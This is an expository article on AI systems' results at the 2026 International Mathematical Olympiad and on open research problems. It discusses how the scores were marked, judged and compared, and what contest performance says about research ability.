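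### Perfect scores in 2026

The 2026 IMO took place in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July, and seven of the 666 contestants scored 42. Within a week, two Chinese companies announced that their AI systems had also scored 42. RedNote, a social media company, entered a model called dots-note-3.0, and Huawei entered a system called Celia.

The journalist Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credits RedNote alone with the first perfect score by an AI model. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, an AFP report, names both RedNote and Huawei as the first to announce their scores. Huawei announced its score on Wednesday 22 July, the day Chen's article appeared. Both systems answered the same paper, so publishing a few hours or days earlier is no evidence that one was better. RedNote's own claim, that no large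 language model had previously earned full marks under the IMO's official judging, was narrower than the headline. It seems to be correct, and Huawei can make the same claim.

RedNote scored 42 with a special program that it had built around a branch of its model, according to *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (van Weelie, 2026). The program generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. RedNote released the model's weights on 14 August but not the branch or the program, so people who download the model shouldn't expect it to score 42 by itself.

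Anthropic tested a model with a much simpler setup. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports that the model solved all six problems without tools. Anthropic limited each attempt to 256,000 tokens and retried any that ran out of space with the model set to think less, which happened for one solution. The model's knowledge ends in May 2026, two months before the exam, so its training data is unlikely to have contained the solutions.

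Claude Opus 5 wrote four independent solutions to each problem, and a panel of AI judges accepted all 24. This is better evidence of reliability than one perfect script, because a model that got each solution right 88% of the time would get all 24 right only about one time in twenty. Human experts then marked one solution per problem and gave each 7 points. Anthropic had specified in advance that they would mark the first of the four, so nobody could pick the best.

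AxiomProver also proved all six problems in Lean, twice as many as AlphaProof had managed in 2024.

### Runs by outsiders

People who had not built the models could now repeat such tests for a few dollars. Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, wrote on LinkedIn that he had given the problems to four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All four scored 42, according to GMA News.

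Cline, which makes a coding agent, ran eight models and published their solutions, scores and prices in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*. Two AI judges marked each proof without being shown which model had written it, and a third settled disagreements. The judges could give partial credit, so the table lists points for complete solutions separately. It applies the 2026 medal cut-offs of 29, 23 and 16.

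| Model | Price | Total | Award | From complete solutions only | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $3.23 | 42 | Gold | 42 | Gold |
| Claude Fable 5 | $17.20 | 41 | Gold | 35 | Gold |
| Kimi K3 | $5.13 | 35 | Gold | 28 | Silver |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.12 | 30 | Gold | 21 | Bronze |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.48 | 30 | Gold | 21 | Bronze |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | $1.07 | 30 | Gold | 21 | Bronze |
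| GLM 5.2 | $2.39 | 21 | Bronze | 21 | Bronze |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | $0.23 | 16 | Bronze | 7 | Honourable mention |

Four of the six golds depend on partial credit from AI judges. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model in Cline's title, solved three problems and earned nine points on the other three. If the judges were two points too generous, its score should have been a silver. They may well have been too generous, because the obvious first ideas on the hardest IMO problems often earn nothing. The judges gave this model 3 points on Problem 3 and 2 on Problem 6, while the median contestant in 2026 scored zero on both.

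The price of 12 cents also understates the cost of achieving the score, because it covers only one run. Cline ran every model several times and kept each model's best result on each problem. Pooling results this way would have won gold for two British silver medallists in 2024. Cline acknowledges that it kept the best results and priced a single run, and adds that the prices leave out the runs it needed to fix faults in its own software.

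Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 42 points in Das's test and 35 in Cline's. Different prompts, a different number of attempts or a more lenient marker could explain the gap. Cline put all its solutions online, so a coordinator could still re-mark them. If the judges were right to accept them, GPT-5.6 Sol produced six complete solutions for just over $3, even with every doubtful point removed.

### The IMO's rules for AI in 2026

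The IMO's regulations do not mention AI. The annual rules for 2026 let deputy leaders and some observers sit the exam under conditions that the host sets, without counting as participants. A similar category could cover AI systems, but the rules don't create one.

AFP gives the fullest public account of the conditions for AI entrants, part of which comes from RedNote. Companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam, and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. RedNote said that the rules strictly prohibited human intervention during testing and that the IMO's organisers marked the solutions. AFP does not say how long the time limit was or mention any limit on computation, tools or the number of attempts, though RedNote's recursive program was evidently allowed.

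These conditions answer some of the complaints from 2025. A common deadline separates contest results from later ones, and a ban on intervention gives companies an explicit rule to follow. The organisers still had no obvious way to enforce the ban if the systems ran on the companies' own computers. IMO's *News* (2026) mentions OpenAI's offer of free ChatGPT subscriptions for gold medallists, but its posts from mid-May to late July include no rules or scores for AI entrants. The public evidence that the marking was official therefore comes from the companies that did well.

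The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence handled this more openly, publishing rules for a separate track for AI models (IOAI, 2026). Developers had to register between 1 June and 15 July, before the contest in August. They received the tasks when the students' rounds began, and each model had a six-hour window on each of two days. The rules also state who makes binding decisions. If organisers publish the list of entrants, advance registration also makes it much harder for a company to withdraw quietly after a bad result.

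The organisers of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, nearly repeated the IMO's difficulties. IOI's *IC 2025 Jul Minutes* (2025) records that invitations for AI companies to compete on site had grown out of sponsorship talks, without the involvement of the committee that oversees the contest. One member warned the others about the "immense backlash" at the IMO, where a lack of transparency had been a main concern. Inviting companies through sponsorship is awkward because the organisers then take money from a company whose score they have to certify.

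### Coordinators, experts, AI judges and the kernel

| Marker | Examples | Mark scheme | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO coordinators | Google in 2025, RedNote in 2026 | The official one | Yes |
| Experts chosen by the developer | OpenAI in 2025 | Their own judgement | Yes |
| AI judges | Anthropic and Cline in 2026 | A rubric from the testers | Possible, but less reliable |
| Lean's kernel | AxiomProver | None needed | No |

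Coordinators have read hundreds of students' attempts at the same problem and know what the jury decided each step was worth, so they can say with more authority than any other marker what a flawed solution would have scored. For a fair comparison with students, the system itself should choose which attempt to submit. If a company's staff pick the best of 100 drafts, the score partly reflects the staff's judgement.

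Experts without the official mark scheme can mark a complete proof as reliably as those who have it, since such a proof is worth 7 under any sensible scheme. They are less reliable when a proof skips a step, because they can't check whether the omission loses a point under the official scheme. This matters more when a score is close to the cut-off. OpenAI's model scored exactly the minimum for gold in 2025, so its gold depended on three people's opinion that none of the five proofs deserved even a small deduction. Claude Opus 5 could have lost 13 of its 42 points in 2026 and still won gold. Anthropic writes that its experts followed the IMO rubric, which probably means the scale from 0 to 7, since the mark schemes are confidential.

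It also matters who chooses the experts. When the IMO marks the host country's team, the leaders from the country that proposed the problem take over as coordinators, with help from the problem's captain. A company that picks its own markers has no such safeguard, although publishing the solutions partly makes up for that.

AI judges made it practical for Anthropic to mark every attempt and report on 24 solutions instead of six. It had a model write a rubric for each problem, checked the rubrics against public solutions, and counted a proof as correct only if three models all accepted it. Two of the three were Anthropic's own, so they may share blind spots with the model they were marking. Human experts agreed with the panel on all six proofs they read. This supports the panel's marks for those proofs, but because all six were correct, it doesn't show whether the panel would reject a wrong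 one.

Google researchers have found that scores from Gemini-based judges correlate well with those from human markers. Correlation across many solutions is enough to rank models on a large benchmark, but it doesn't guarantee the right score on a single six-problem paper, such as the one where two points decided the colour of DeepSeek's medal.

Lean's kernel checks a proof without a marking scheme, and the result doesn't depend on which company built the system, though people still have to check the formal statements and any answers. Without partial credit, Seed-Prover would have scored 28 points in 2025 instead of 30, provided someone had also verified the geometry.

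Mixing the methods works better than relying on any one. A developer could have AI judges mark every attempt, then give human experts a blind sample that includes proofs the judges rejected and some with planted errors. That would show how often the AI judges accept a bad proof, which Anthropic's six proofs could not show because all of them were correct. None of the four markers can determine how a proof was produced, so someone who watched the run has to report the time taken, the number of attempts and any human help.

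## What does a contest score say about other mathematics?

By the summer of 2026, several AI systems could solve every problem on an IMO exam. Mathematicians had been arguing for a year about what a perfect score would mean outside contests.

### The objection and the reply

After the first gold-level scores in July 2025, Emily Riehl wrote in Scientific American that a research problem can take nine years, while the IMO takes nine hours. She quoted Kevin Buzzard, who said that he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal but was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there".

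Contestants also know, as researchers do not, that every problem has a solution that a student can find in an afternoon without inventing new theory. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge this limit for AlphaProof, writing that contest problems draw on a fixed library of concepts, whereas research keeps adding new ones. *First Proof* (2026), the founding paper of a project that tests AI on mathematicians' own problems, calls contest questions an artificial domain unlike creative research.

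Research results soon followed the 2025 olympiad. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians who had dismissed AI models as too error-prone began to try them after the contest and found they could help with new mathematics. In December 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its agent Aletheia had solved four problems posed by Paul Erdős without human help. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane.

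This sequence of events is suggestive, but it can't show how often AI succeeds at research. Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture, quoted in *FrontierMath Erdős*, that "successes are announced and failures are not".

### Nine of 353 Erdős statements

Google DeepMind ran the first large test of formal proof search on a fixed list of open problems (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*). Its agent, AlphaProof Nexus, tried to prove or disprove each of the 353 Erdős statements then in a public collection of open problems. It settled nine, or 2.5%.

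In the strongest version of the agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro drafts a proof with gaps, AlphaProof tries to fill them, and an evolutionary search builds new drafts from the ones that a cheaper model ranks highest.

One of the nine, Problem 125, concerns sums of two numbers, the first from the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and the second from the set whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether these sums have positive density, meaning that they make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N for every large N. The agent showed that they do not, because some powers of 3 lie very close to powers of 4, and near them the gaps in the two sets line up. The agent had first solved the problem under a different meaning of "density", which exposed an ambiguity in the original question. It then solved the corrected version too.

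The nine statements belong to seven problems, and *FrontierMath Erdős* counts only four of the seven as unambiguously solved. The agent settled two of the three parts of Problem 12 and only a variant of Problem 138.

Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost at a few hundred dollars per solved problem, not counting the 344 failures. Even at $100 each, those failures would add about $3,800 to the cost of each solved problem.

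The team then tried simpler agents on the nine solved statements. A basic agent, in which Gemini writes Lean and revises it using the error messages, solved all nine. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on Problems 125 and 138 but cost roughly twice as much on most of the others. This comparison can't show which agent would solve more open problems, because the team didn't run the basic agent on the other 344 statements.

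AlphaProof on its own solved none of the nine problems. The test may understate what it can do, because AlphaProof used only its ordinary search, without the extra training on variants that it had needed at the 2024 IMO. Even so, its strong contest record did not carry over to problems that a general-purpose language model could solve with feedback from Lean.

### Mathematicians with AlphaProof as a tool

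AlphaProof was more useful as part of Nexus, which Google DeepMind's researchers and outside mathematicians tried on their own questions. In algebraic geometry, Nexus solved two of the four open problems they gave it, one of which had been well known for about 15 years. In optimization, it found a better schedule for a known algorithm's step sizes, without being told which schedule to use, and proved that the algorithm converges faster than anyone had shown.

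A problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list of open questions needed more human help. Nexus first solved a version with real numbers, but Green explained that the intended question was about complex numbers, and Nexus couldn't solve that version directly. Numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample, people stated it in Lean, and Nexus proved that it worked.

The graph reconstruction conjecture asks whether one can recover a network from the pieces left after deleting each point in turn. Nexus proved one variant but produced only partial proofs of a more ambitious one. The collaborators still found such partial proofs helpful because Lean had checked everything except the marked gaps, so they could concentrate on those. But these examples come from the developers themselves and don't give a success rate for mathematicians in general.

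Tsoukalas and colleagues examined failed attempts on the Erdős statements. They found that the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem, or relied on supposedly known results that did not exist.

### Conjectures that few people had tried

The same team also tested Nexus on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue of number sequences. It proved 44, or 9%. The OEIS conjectures were probably easier than the Erdős problems, because Gemini had chosen ones that were not famous and looked suitable for automatic proof.

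Three months later, *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had settled 147 of the same conjectures (30%), with a spending limit of $50 per conjecture. The model worked in a simple loop with a text editor, a command line and Lean. Each success cost about $10 on average, roughly what Google DeepMind estimated for Nexus. Claude Opus 4.8 was about three months newer than the model inside Nexus, so the gain doesn't prove that simple agents are better.

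Giving the models 476,000 mathematics papers to consult made no difference to their scores. This may be partly because there was little to find, as 47% of the conjectures concern sequences whose OEIS entries list no links or references. Adamczewski thinks most of the conjectures had received little attention. An open problem can be easy if nobody has seriously tried it, so open status is a poorer guide to difficulty than a place on an IMO paper, which hundreds of strong students have attempted.

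Lists of open problems can also include problems that people have already solved. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) discusses an AI search through 700 Erdős conjectures labelled open, which produced 13 results. Some of the 13 were solutions that the AI found in existing papers, so 13 out of 700 overstates the rate of new proofs.

### First Proof

First Proof's problems aren't limited to a contest's fixed set of ideas, but it keeps some of a contest's other advantages. Mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that they have solved but not published, so a proof is known to exist. For the second round, in June 2026, the known proof could be at most eight pages long. The problems ranged from probability to von Neumann algebras, which are far from any school syllabus.

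In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers themselves ran four publicly available systems for up to 24 hours without human help. The systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Thirty experts marked the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them, and a solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions.

Between them, the systems solved seven of the ten problems. According to Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, the best system, ProofCouncil, solved six or seven, depending on whether a borderline solution counts, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four or five. ProofCouncil used the same OpenAI model with other models as advisers, and its run cost at least $3,186, compared with $117 for ChatGPT.

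The systems did best when a similar result was already in print. Three of them solved Problem 2, contributed by Richard Schwartz, by adapting a proof he had published for a related question. Some copied his labels without citing him. But one solution to Problem 5, on random processes, took a new route that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, in metric geometry.

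Referees also complained that the solutions explained routine steps in great detail and rushed through the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. Tsoukalas and colleagues found much the same faults in Nexus's failed drafts. Lean rejected those drafts, but experts had to find the faults in these solutions by reading them.

In the third round, in October 2026, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The other three systems solved four, three and none. Each round had different problems, so the rise from six or seven to nine doesn't measure progress precisely. But Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that in February, in the organisers'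 own tests for the first round, the best public models proved only two of ten. Easier problems alone are unlikely to explain so large a rise in eight months.

| Test | Solution known to exist? | Checked by | Best single system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős statements, May 2026 | No | Lean | 9 of 353 |
| OEIS conjectures, August 2026 | No | Lean | 147 of 492 |
| First Proof, June 2026 | Yes | Referees | 6 or 7 of 10 |
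| First Proof, October 2026 | Yes | Referees | 9 of 10 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, September 2026 | No | Lean | 2 of 68 |

The First Proof scores are probably higher mainly because every problem had a fairly short solution. Lean also makes the other tests harder. A Nature feature from May 2026 notes that people can so far express only a limited range of mathematics in Lean, and a prover may have to prove standard theorems that Mathlib lacks before using them.

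### New theorems with Lean proofs

The 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős are a much harder set than the 353 statements. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős problems, chose them because a solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them within the official $300 limit. Luck doesn't explain this result, because the model also solved both in every further attempt, ten out of ten in all.

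With more money and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved three others, including Problem 1. This problem asks for n positive whole numbers such that every selection from them has a different sum, with the largest number as small as possible. Powers of two work, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 for n = 4, but the set 3, 5, 6 and 7 is slightly better because its largest number is 7. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

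GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, some set of n numbers has a largest member below that fraction of 2ⁿ. The best previous construction had reached about 22% of 2ⁿ. The proof builds the sets from grids of fractions, but it doesn't establish how many numbers a set needs to get below a given fraction. Two of four attempts succeeded, at $405 and $1,384, so the result doesn't count towards the official score.

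According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, Timothy Gowers has argued that the best-known AI breakthroughs are mostly counterexamples, and that searching for examples suits machines. Problem 1 fits this description, but Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, does not. The conjecture is that any network with enough connections contains every tree (a connected network without loops) of a certain size. This is easy to prove for trees with three points. If a network of n points has more than n/2 connections, two connections must share a point, and those two form the tree. GPT-6 Astra proved the conjecture for trees of every size in one of three attempts, for $363 and in 20 hours.

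The Lean checker Comparator accepted both proofs, so the theorems are established even though mathematicians have only begun to study the arguments. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures solved none of them.

In October 2026, OpenAI published a wide range of further results from an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. OpenAI also released figures on how many problems the model had attempted, which partly answers Tao's complaint.

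### Putting known proofs into Lean

A Lean proof of a famous theorem can also show a different ability, that of formalizing a known proof. In autumn 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Axiom Math published one of the classification of finite simple groups. People had proved both theorems decades earlier. The AI agents formalized those arguments by finding a precise version of every step and building whatever Mathlib lacked.

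*LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a smaller case in which credit for discovery is easy to separate from credit for formalization. Aletheia had found the main proof for Erdős Problem 1051, and mathematicians had written it up. The LeanMarathon agent then received the paper and a list of theorems to formalize. From this paper and one other, it produced Lean proofs of seven theorems, about 27,000 lines in all.

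Harmonic's Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours, although it had proved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. An olympiad solution in Lean needs few new definitions, while a research paper may need dozens of lemmas that fit together. A contest score is therefore weak evidence of how well a system will handle research papers.

### Which inferences held up

Two models took three of the tests, which allows a direct comparison. The IMO column gives Cline's best-of-several scores.

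| Model | 2026 IMO | OEIS sample, $200 limit | FrontierMath Erdős, $300 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 of 42 | 43 of 100 | 0 of 68 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 of 42 | 44 of 100 | 0 of 68 |

Some people took the 2025 scores as a sign that AI would soon prove new theorems, and they were right. But a model with a near-perfect contest score could solve almost half of one collection of open problems and none of another, so the score doesn't show how hard a problem the model can solve.

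Weaknesses in contests were also a poor guide to other mathematics. AlphaProof did worst at combinatorics, yet three of GPT-6 Astra's five Erdős solutions are about networks, a central part of combinatorics. This shows that the weakness was not a lasting barrier. It doesn't mean combinatorics has become the easiest subject for AI, because the two systems are very different and Erdős liked such problems.

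GPT-6 Astra needed 27 hours for its first disproof of a conjecture from 1931, so Riehl's contrast between nine hours and nine years does not describe a limit on AI. We can't predict how long a machine will need for a problem from the years people have spent on it.

The part of the objection about new concepts remains largely untested, because people chose the questions and supplied the definitions in all these evaluations. Abouzaid and colleagues consider producing interesting conjectures or useful definitions at least as important as proving theorems, but they write that they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether an AI can do it.
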